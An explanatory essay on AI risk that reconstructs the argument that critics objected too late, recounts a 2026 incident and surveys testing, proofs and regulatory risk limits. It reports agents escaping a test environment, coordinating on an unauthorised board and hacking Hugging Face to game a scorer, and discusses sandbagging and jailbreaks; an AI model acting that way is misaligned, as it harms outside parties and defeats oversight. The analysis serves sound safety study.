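# Can AI be developed without risk, and what do developers and critics owe now that it is under way?

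## What is the argument, and who makes it?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since at least 2023, critics have publicly urged these developers to slow down or stop, and by 2026 many of the critics were the developers' own staff. The critics are concerned about cyberattacks and lost jobs, among other things, but they call for a stop mostly because they worry about catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a society or all humanity, including human extinction.

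A common reply accepts that AI carries risk and holds that the objection has come too late to count. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI development was never free of risk.
2. The technology is now too far along to halt.
3. The people who now object should have examined the risks earlier.
4. Therefore developers and governments may set their calls aside.

This argument is a reconstruction, since no single author is known to have put all four steps together, and some of the people who come closest to one step deny another. But similar arguments are familiar from ordinary life. For example, a neighbour who complains about a house extension after the walls are up may be told that building work always has its dangers, that the builders can hardly leave now, and that the plans were on display in the town hall for months.

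### Terms

Risk combines the chance of a harm with how bad the harm would be. If a cyclist has a one-in-fifty chance each year of losing a $500 bicycle to a thief, the expected loss is $10 a year, which most people wouldn't worry about. A one-in-fifty chance of dying on the same bicycle is a far greater risk because the harm is so much worse. Residual risk is what remains after people apply every safeguard in use. For example, a careful driver with a seat belt, airbags and new brakes still has some chance of dying on the way to work.

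"Responsible" has two senses that people often confuse when they argue about AI. If a pan catches fire in a shared kitchen, the flatmate who left the stove on has backward-looking responsibility, meaning they can be blamed or made to pay for what has already happened. The flatmate standing beside the extinguisher has forward-looking responsibility, a duty to prevent or repair harm from now on, whoever is to blame.

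Due diligence is the investigation a careful person makes before acting, joining, investing or accusing, such as having a house surveyed before buying it. Anyone who tells the critics of AI that they should have examined the risks earlier is accusing them of neglecting due diligence.

The words halt, pause and pacing also mean different things. A halt would end the training of more capable frontier models with no set date for resuming. A pause would stop it for a fixed time or until developers meet a stated condition. Pacing would slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, much as a driver in fog slows down enough to brake within the distance they can see. Pauses have already happened on a small scale. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had stopped training its GPT-6 Astra model for a little more than two weeks after its agents behaved in ways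 it had not intended.

### The events of 2026

On 8 July OpenAI began running models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, models that use software tools to work through tasks by themselves. OpenAI meant the agents to stay inside a closed test environment, but some got out. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, investigated with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

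OpenAI learned of this late. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports an internal alert on 19 July, evidence on 20 July that OpenAI's own agents were the attackers, and a public admission on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said that day that he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

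METR and Redwood found that the agents went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting their answers. Early reports had described a theft of test answers, but the agents had already worked out how to produce answers without solving the problems as the test's creators intended. The creators suspected that some of the problems were too hard for anyone to solve.

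Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was slight, but the incident caused alarm because hundreds of agents had cooperated in attacking an outside company while the company running them noticed nothing. Axios reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test environment. This is a concrete residual risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further and worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a forecast by the head of a competing developer, and the July events cannot confirm it. The failures of containment and monitoring are better supported. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered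 a faster response, and METR and Redwood worked from more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts. Their remit covered only 7 to 13 July, so there is no comparable outside check on the build-up, which began in May.

A week after OpenAI's admission, on 28 July, employees of rival developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version carries 1,171 names, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Josh Gottheimer (2026), a US congressman who endorsed the statement, reported in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* that the count had passed 1,300 by 4 August. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of them and told Nolan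 (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they did not want a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the drafters for distinguishing preparation from action, and pacing from a pause or shutdown. He also observed that many opponents began by ignoring both distinctions.

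On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The next day Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

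Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He proposes a three-step plan for pacing, which begins with outside evaluators inside each company, and says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

The heads of several other companies agreed within a day or so. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the general direction. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, thought a cartel was forming. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had said the week before that AI laboratories play up security problems to sell security products.

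President Donald Trump gave the US government's first response, telling reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, that "whoever wins with AI wins", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*.

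The same day, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, asked whether China's advances in AI threatened American security, warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times criticised Amodei's call more directly, quoting Chinese experts who objected to treating AI safety as a contest between the two countries, as Zee News' *Trump vs. Silicon Valley* reports. Both governments' positions later changed. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was applauding White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and citing a White House accord that favoured measures like the embedded evaluators.

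### Who holds each part

Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that AI development was never free of risk. Amodei treats this as obvious in the November essay: "As with anything in life, we can never reduce risks to precisely zero." In the next sentence he adds that the right choices can make the risks very small, and this is where people start to disagree. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that careless developers can make matters much worse, but complains that Amodei asserts the good outcome more than he argues for it. The disagreement is about how large the remaining risk is, and knowing that it is above zero does not help settle that.

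The belief that it is too late to stop predates the events of 2026. Greg Benson, a computer scientist at the University of San Francisco, held it in 2023, during the debate over an open letter that asked for a pause. "A pause is virtually impossible at this point," Benson told ITPro for *What would pausing AI development actually achieve?*, arguing that individuals could already build and run their own language models and nobody could enforce a ban. Three years later, Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The first claim is factual, and the second is a judgment about what ought to happen. The reasons Amodei gives (authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, safe AI is possible) mostly support the second. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe in safe AI, which presupposes that at least one company can stop.

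Ordinary readers also say that AI can't be stopped, but with regret. In a poll that Live Science reported in *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, 46 percent of 1,787 respondents wanted AI development to stop now, and another 30 percent wanted to delay it until there were proper safeguards. Yet most of the people who left comments thought it was already too late. One of them, Kate Sarginson, was glad to be too old to see the catastrophe. Readers who choose to answer a website's poll are a poor sample of the public, but the comments show that a person can think AI unstoppable without excusing its developers. The same belief evidently circulates inside the companies, because Coxon, in posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives at length in Turkish, urges researchers not to put their heads down and tell themselves that it is happening anyway. In *Who Should Pace the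 Frontier?*, the commentator Dave Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation shapes what companies find it profitable to build.

The charge that critics should have examined the risks earlier is the hardest part of the argument to attribute to anyone. David Sacks, a technology investor and a frequent critic of Amodei, comes closest to making it. He told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic" and added that the easiest way for them not to build superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than humans) was to agree not to build it. Trump has similarly mocked Amodei for posing as a "perfect little angel". But both men are questioning the critics' sincerity, not whether they studied the risks early enough. Someone could have studied the risks carefully in 2016 and still have mixed motives in 2026. Sacks's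 advice also makes sense only if the companies are able to stop, which contradicts another part of the argument.

If Benson and Amodei are both right, there was never a good time to call for a pause. Benson thought in 2023 that it was already too late. Amodei now writes that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers.

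### Two conclusions

"May set their calls aside" can mean that developers are permitted to carry on as before, or that the critics have lost the right to complain. The second reading concerns the critics' standing and leaves open whether the developers are behaving well. People easily move from one reading to the other, but the two rest on different premises, and neither follows from the premises as they stand.

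The conclusion that developers may carry on draws on the claims that AI was never free of risk and that nobody can now halt it. Both claims describe how things are, and a description alone doesn't establish what anyone may do. The argument also needs a premise something like "if an activity was never free of risk and nobody can halt it, the people engaged in it may go on as before." Stated openly, that premise looks weak. Banking, drug manufacture and nuclear energy can all inflict huge damage, as a columnist points out in The Irish Times' *'I told you so' will be too late*, and governments still regulate them. Hardly anyone proposes to abolish banks, but few people conclude from this that bankers may do as they like.

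A more modest premise, which many philosophers accept, is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible ("ought implies can"). Combined with the claim that a halt is impossible, it does imply that nobody has a duty to bring one about. But that does not permit developers to carry on as before, because they may still have a duty to pause, slow down or change how they work in other ways. It also does not answer most of the critics of 2026, who asked for less than a halt. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools, and Amodei asked for a slower pace. Among the critics in the sequence above, Sanders came closest to asking for a halt, but he promised a bill for a pause, together with a ban on superintelligence.

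The conclusion about the critics' standing to object depends on the charge that they failed to do due diligence. That charge concerns what they should have done years ago. It implies that they should be silent now only if people who failed to examine a risk when they had the chance may not object to it later. Some version of this premise is intuitive, since people resent complaints from someone who helped cause a problem or earned a salary from it, sometimes fairly. But the premise applies only to those who had the chance to examine the risk. Coxon, who spent three years inside the two companies, arguably did, but a Hugging Face customer who first heard of runaway agents in July 2026 did not.

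A critic who has lost standing to complain may still have a true complaint. A neighbour who ignored the plans in the town hall may still be right that the new beam is cracked, and the builder has to check. Karpf treats Amodei in much this way. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public, and he does not want Amodei to set the pace, but he agrees with him that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. The Irish Times columnist likewise finds suspicion of the industry's motives reasonable and still supports the slowdown. Any blame the critics deserve for speaking late is backward-looking responsibility, and it does not reduce the developer's forward-looking duty to prevent harm.

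## Can AI be developed with no risk at all?

The first step of the argument, that AI development was never free of risk, is true, and the reasons for this also limit how much anyone can find out about the size of the risk. A developer could test a model or prove something about it mathematically, but neither method can show that the model carries no risk.

### What clean tests show

Suppose that a model fails on some fraction p of the tasks people give it, and that a tester tries it on n tasks drawn at random from the same pool. Each task has a chance of 1 − p of going well, so the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tester sees no failures, p is probably small, but how small? By convention, statisticians discard any value of p that would have produced such a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value that survives is the solution of

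(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, which is a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the model may still fail as often as 3 times in 10,000. If people use it a billion times a day, that could mean 300,000 failures a day. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, a tester needs about 3 billion trials without a failure. The true rate may be zero, but no number of trials can show that it is.

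Most of those failures would be trivial, such as a wrong date in a summary. The same arithmetic applies to rare disasters, but these are harder to test for because testing couldn't continue after a failure that made a society collapse.

A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car that failed at exactly that rate would still have a 37 percent chance of covering a million miles without a failure. The rule of three gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of about three failures per million miles.

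Engineers who need very low failure rates therefore reason about the parts of a system instead of relying on counting clean trials. Flight controls on an aircraft are allowed to fail at most once in a billion working hours, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026). Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 3 billion clean hours, or more than 340,000 years of flying for a single aircraft. But if two components each fail about once in 32,000 hours, and do so independently, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Eleven years of clean running would be enough to support the figure for each component. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, with several different models each checking for malicious inputs. However, models that learned from much the same text may not fail independently, because they may all miss the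 same attack.

Levy and Perl propose a statistical shortcut for estimating the chance of a failure that has not been observed. They make many small random changes to an input, record the model's confidence in its best wrong answer each time, and fit a bell curve to the results. Engineers can similarly estimate the chance of a record flood from ordinary high-water marks. On networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for an exact count, the estimates were off by less than 1 percent. But their accuracy depends on how well the curve fits, and Levy and Perl concede that it may fit badly. The method also covers only accidental errors, not deliberate attacks.

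### When tests mislead

The rule of three assumes that the test tasks come from the same pool as the real ones, which they rarely do. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which trivial changes to the format of a prompt made leading language models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them, at rates of 5 to 20 percent. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Those users were looking for weaknesses rather than picking prompts at random. Once an attacker finds a weakness that random prompts hit once in a billion tries, he or she can exploit it every time.

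The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that developers' pre-release testing fundamentally doesn't work. People tend to keep discovering new abilities in frontier models for many months after release. He also worries that a capable model may notice that it is being tested and hide what it can do, which developers call sandbagging. The results can then be trusted only if the model is unable or disinclined to deceive its testers, which is one of the things the tests ought to establish. Häggström concludes that the procedure is largely circular and so, strictly speaking, useless.

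Tests still seem to have some use even if a model can deceive its testers. A model that breaks into another company's systems during a test has certainly shown that it can. Deception makes good results less trustworthy but doesn't cast doubt on bad ones, so tests can still give a developer reason to stop even where they can't give it much reason to go ahead.

Testing also carries risks, because the developer has to run the model to test it. Eleven months before OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment, Häggström gave the example of a model so persuasive that it manipulates the staff testing it. He drew a parallel with the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945. Some of the physicists involved had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them investigated and reported that this was very unlikely, but called further work "highly desirable". The people in charge went ahead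 with the test without knowing, as we now do, that the atmosphere could not ignite.

### What a proof can give

A proof can cover every possible input, which no set of tests can do. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, gives a small example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. He and a colleague trained a neural network to add binary numbers, used an automated tool to extract the network's method as ordinary code, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those not seen in training.

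No general checker can read the code of any AI system and always correctly determine whether it is safe. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what a program does, meaning the outputs it gives for its inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length, which are often easy to check. Safety is a matter of behaviour, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) stresses in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, so the theorem applies to it.

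Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, give an informal version of the proof. Suppose somebody builds a perfect checker. Someone else could then write a program that runs a copy of the checker on the program's own code. The program does something unsafe if the verdict is "safe", and behaves safely if the verdict is "unsafe". The checker is wrong either way, so it wasn't perfect.

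The theorem is about arbitrary programs. People can still prove things about a particular program, as Tegmark did, and a checker can avoid mistakes altogether if it sometimes answers "don't know". Melo and colleagues argue that engineers should start from a few components that they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety, which would still give them infinitely many programs to choose from. They also describe a filter, in which a judging program inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless reply. The combination is safe by construction, provided that the model always finishes its work and the judge is always right. Nobody knows how to write such a judge for the rule "do no harm", though it is easy for a rule like "never output a number above 1".

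Matthew Fox, a physicist at the University of Colorado, doubts that Rice's theorem applies as widely as most people think. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), he develops a separate formalism for traits such as being contained or moral, and finds that one can't in general use the theorem to determine whether a machine has them. If Fox is right, a general checker for some of these traits may be logically possible, though that is a long way from having one.

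In practice, size is a more serious obstacle than Rice's theorem. A network that takes inputs of a fixed length has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could check them all. But a 125-character prompt takes up 1,000 bits, which allows about 10³⁰¹ different inputs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some methods avoid trying every input, but Levy and Perl report that these methods become unworkable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons, far fewer than frontier models have.

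A proof may also go out of date. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can certify one fixed system at one moment, but shows that no algorithm can determine in general whether the certificate will still hold after the system next changes its own code. This matters for AI that improves itself. Developers could refuse any change that comes without its own proof, but they would then have to turn down many harmless improvements, and a competitor might accept changes without proof.

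### Yampolskiy's case against full control

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further and argues that advanced AI can never be fully under human control. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe opportunity. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants to use a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

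Yampolskiy argues that none of these four kinds of control can give people both complete safety and complete control. Explicit control fails when someone orders the AI to disobey, because it can't obey that order without disobeying. Delegated control leaves people with no control, and the two kinds in between trade off some safety against some control.

The paradox's logic is valid, but it rules out only perfect obedience to every possible order. Nobody can obey the order "Disobey!", and a car doesn't need to be able to obey it to get its passengers home alive. The paradox doesn't establish how often a well-designed machine would do something terrible.

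Yampolskiy also draws on impossibility results from a dozen or so other fields, including Rice's theorem. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had already replied to arguments of this kind that engineers get to design the machine and don't have to control one that arrives from outer space. Yampolskiy agrees in theory but thinks safety researchers are unlikely to build the first general AI. A big machine-learning conference may draw 10,000 people, and its safety workshop perhaps 100. Even if the safety researchers are ten times as productive as everyone else, he estimates, they have only about a 9 percent chance of building it first, which leaves a 91 percent chance that it will in effect be an arbitrary program. This is a guess about who will get there first, and workshop attendance is a poor guide to how a company designs its models. A better reason to doubt that Russell's reply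 covers today's frontier models is that developers train them instead of writing them line by line, and only partly understand the resulting networks.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to take up Russell's challenge with their 2024 proposal for "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or at least a reliable upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover roads, weather and other drivers, and the specification would include rules against hitting people.

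One objection is that the proof applies to a model of the world, which may differ from the world itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One can prove from a computer's circuit diagram that a program cannot alter a certain memory cell. But in a "rowhammer" attack, the program rapidly rewrites the cells on either side, and the electrical disturbance changes the one in the middle. The proof contained no mistake, but real transistors don't behave exactly like the ones in the diagram.

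If this can happen inside a computer, proofs about the rest of the world will be much harder. Andrew Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with the rules, a prover would need very accurate data about the starting state. The AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals for proofs about biology would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

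Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection. They reply that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must itself predict the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. That may be so, but a dangerous AI's ability to predict the world doesn't give humans a model they can check, least of all before the AI exists. Their other main reply is better. Every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down, so that people can check them and allow for error. For instance, if the model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, a proof of safety over 1,000 steps gives at least a 99.9 percent chance of safety in reality. Over a million steps, which take less than twelve days at one step a second, the guarantee falls to about 37 percent. So even "guaranteed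 safe" AI, as its inventors define it, carries some risk, though achieving it would let people put a number on that risk.

David Dalrymple went on to direct a programme along these lines, Safeguarded AI, at ARIA, a British government research agency. In November 2025 he explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that the programme would no longer fund a team to build specialised AI, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. It would instead fund tools for producing and checking proofs, and the leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections in power grids and water systems. In the revised plan, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, large numbers of AI agents produce verified products in bulk. ARIA rightly presents these changes as broadening the toolkit. But it is much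 easier to specify what a firewall should do than what a general-purpose AI should do, and developers would still have to work out what to prove about such an AI even if proofs became easier to produce.

### No risk, negligible risk and known risk

People who argue about whether AI is "safe" often confuse three standards. "No risk" means a probability of exactly zero. "Negligible risk" means a probability so low that a sensible person would ignore it. "Known risk" means that somebody has measured the risk or put a reliable limit on it. A player of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers faces a known risk that is far from negligible. Someone who eats an unidentified mushroom may face a negligible risk without knowing that it is negligible.

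Häggström, a severe critic of the AI companies, accepts that nobody can bring risk down to zero. He wouldn't object to a new model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, because he thinks he runs a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street. The First World War, for example, began with a wrong turn in Sarajevo. But he warns that risks add up. If each new release had a 2 percent chance of causing human extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. His complaint is that the actual risk is, in his judgment, well into double-digit percentages, and that the developers haven't shown it to be negligible.

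Tegmark would accept some risk from AI, provided the risk is known. The law he asks for would ban artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at most mental tasks) only where it comes without quantitative safety bounds, in the way that the United States bans drugs whose makers can't say how many patients will suffer side effects. His position is easy to mistake for a demand for no risk because in *Provably Safe AI* he also wants to make certain harms impossible under the laws of physics.

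Yudkowsky and Soares, who want AI development to stop altogether, answer the title question of *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* with "No." They doubt that such a proof is possible in principle, think it probably wouldn't be worth it, and approve of society taking justified risks. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, where faulty seat belts are beside the point. Many people think they are wrong about the danger, but pointing out that no technology is perfectly safe doesn't answer their argument.

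Among prominent critics, Yampolskiy comes closest to demanding zero risk. He writes in one paper that AI will never be 100 percent safe, that anything less is not enough where human existence is at stake, and that for such dangers "there is no such thing as partial safety". But he allows in the same paper that a system with limited capabilities could be very beneficial and present only a limited risk. He also thought that imperfect solutions might be better than nothing. Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, is more categorical. In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, a Scientific American opinion piece written after the upheaval at OpenAI in November 2023, Hunt argues that we "can't accept probabilistic solutions" and calls for a global pause. Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, told Hunt that nothing in the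 real world is perfect, and that the question is whether a solution is good enough.

Hunt defends this demand by arguing that a superintelligence would find and exploit any hole in its restraints, however small. This is the earlier point about attackers, who don't pick their inputs at random. But if Hunt is right, the chance of disaster is high, so the argument gives us no reason to reject an AI whose chance of causing disaster really was tiny.

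### How far the first premise goes

No developer can guarantee that AI will be free of risk, so a critic who demands that guarantee is asking for a permanent halt and ought to say so. Most critics ask for something else, and pointing out that AI always carries some risk doesn't answer them. Both a pocket calculator and a machine with an even chance of ending civilisation carry some risk, so knowing that a risk exists can't help anyone decide which to build. To decide, we need to know how large the risk is, what level is acceptable, and how it compares with the risks of going without the technology.

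The premise also makes the risk sound more fixed than it is. Some of the danger in July 2026 came from slow responses to warning signs, as OpenAI conceded, and a developer can't excuse that part by saying that some risk always remains. There has always been some risk, but the amount has changed. Yampolskiy himself regards a program that plays noughts and crosses as completely safe. People who didn't object to that program, or to the chatbots of 2022, haven't thereby accepted the risk from a thousand agents that can break into other companies' computers.

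## How much risk is acceptable, and who has set a figure?

Regulators of other dangerous industries accepted long ago that they could not eliminate risk, so they had to decide how much to allow. British employers must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) traces the meaning of the phrase to a 1949 court case about whether the National Coal Board should have secured the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The Court of Appeal held that employers must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it, and that cost matters less as the risk grows. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes the test as one of gross disproportion. An employer may leave out a safeguard only if the money, time or trouble it requires would far outweigh the risk it would avert.

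For example, suppose each of 100 factory workers has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of being killed by a certain machine. Over 20 years, that comes to an expected 0.2 deaths. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, so a guard that removed the danger would be worth about £200,000. If the guard costs £250,000, the employer should probably still buy it, because the test is weighted towards safety. If it costs £50 million, the employer may do without it.

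By itself, this rule would permit any risk that was expensive enough to reduce. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) therefore divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever their benefits, barring exceptional reasons. People tolerate risks in the middle region for their benefits, provided that the risks are properly assessed, kept ALARP and reviewed as knowledge improves. Risks in the bottom region are about as small as those people ignore in daily life, and inspectors seldom ask for further measures to reduce them.

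The boundaries go back to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which asked the regulator to publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. ONR uses the same scheme in its 2026 consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. The table gives the main British figures and the aviation standard.

| What the figure measures | Upper limit | Level below which regulators seldom ask for more |
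|---|---|---|
| A worker's chance of dying in a year because of the work | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| A member of the public's chance of dying in a year from a risk that others impose | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| One person's chance of dying in a year from radiation after accidents at a nuclear site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| The yearly chance of an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 people or more | 1 in 5,000 | None |
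| The yearly chance of nuclear accidents at a site that kill 100 people or more, at once or eventually | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| The chance per flight hour of a particular failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely | 1 in 1 billion | None |

ONR applies its nuclear risk figures of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per year to a single person, though *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) quotes them as risks per plant. If a plant exposed 10,000 neighbours to the upper limit, it would kill one of them a year on average. Most industries keep risks well below the limits. A British construction worker had about a 1 in 21,000 chance of dying at work in 1999–2000, and the employer still had a duty to reduce that risk.

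The aviation figure covers one kind of failure at a time. European guidance explains where it came from. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's own systems. Regulators therefore allowed those systems one serious accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways and gave each an equal share, or one per billion flight hours. Less serious failures are allowed to happen more often. European rules for a class of air taxis allow a minor one once in 1,000 flight hours, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

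The US Federal Aviation Administration's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one that is not expected to happen in the combined working lives of all aeroplanes of a given type. This fits quite well with a standard of one in a billion per flight hour. If 1,000 aeroplanes each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they log 90 million hours, and a failure with those odds has about a 9 percent chance of happening to any of them.

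None of these figures suits a risk to everyone at once. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 for each of 8 billion people could mean 800,000 separate deaths a year or a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that everyone dies together. The individual limit treats these alike, so regulators have separate limits for accidents that kill many people. If we extended HSE's limit for 50 deaths in proportion, so that an accident twice as deadly had to be half as likely, the limit for 8 billion deaths would be 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE intends the 50-death limit only for major industrial sites, so it isn't a standard for AI. But HSE also holds that society rejects some hazards because "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood".

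### Capability thresholds

No regulator is known to have set a figure of this kind for frontier AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The companies could define these thresholds by probability, but most chose capability thresholds. For instance, a developer might decide that a model needs stronger safeguards before release if it can help a novice make a biological weapon.

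The risk from a model depends only partly on its capabilities. An insurer estimating the chance of a fatal crash would consider a car's top speed, but also who drives it and where. Similarly, the risk from a model that can accurately answer questions about biological weapons depends on how many people want to make them, what other obstacles they face and how well the safeguards work.

Companies also differ in what they do when a model crosses a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues report that Meta may withhold the model or stop developing it, while Anthropic and OpenAI apply stronger safeguards. Developers often include no safety margin for mistakes in their own tests.

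Capability thresholds have a practical advantage because a developer can test whether a model completes a task, but has no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Raman and colleagues warn that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may be too broad to show whether a model is above or below a threshold. Still, a developer who releases a model just below a capability threshold has decided to accept whatever risk it carries, as an aviation regulator does, but without stating a figure.

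### A moving baseline

Many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to some baseline. This is often sensible. If a library book already contains a recipe for a poison, a chatbot that repeats it adds little danger. But the marginal risk depends on the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, the world at an earlier date, their own previous model and competitors' models.

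Suppose that AI gives each member of the public a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a year, a tenth of HSE's limit, and that developers may release any model that raises this risk by no more than 10 percent. If each release raises it by the full 10 percent, the first brings it to 1.1 in 100,000 and the second to 1.21 in 100,000. After 25 releases, the risk is about 10.8 times the original (1.1²⁵) and exceeds HSE's limit, although every developer kept to the rule. If they had measured each model against the original risk, the second release would have broken the rule, because it brought the total increase to 21 percent.

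Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they avoid this problem by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. Under that rule, the baseline can only move towards safety. The problem arises when regulators or developers permit small increases in risk and nobody tracks the total.

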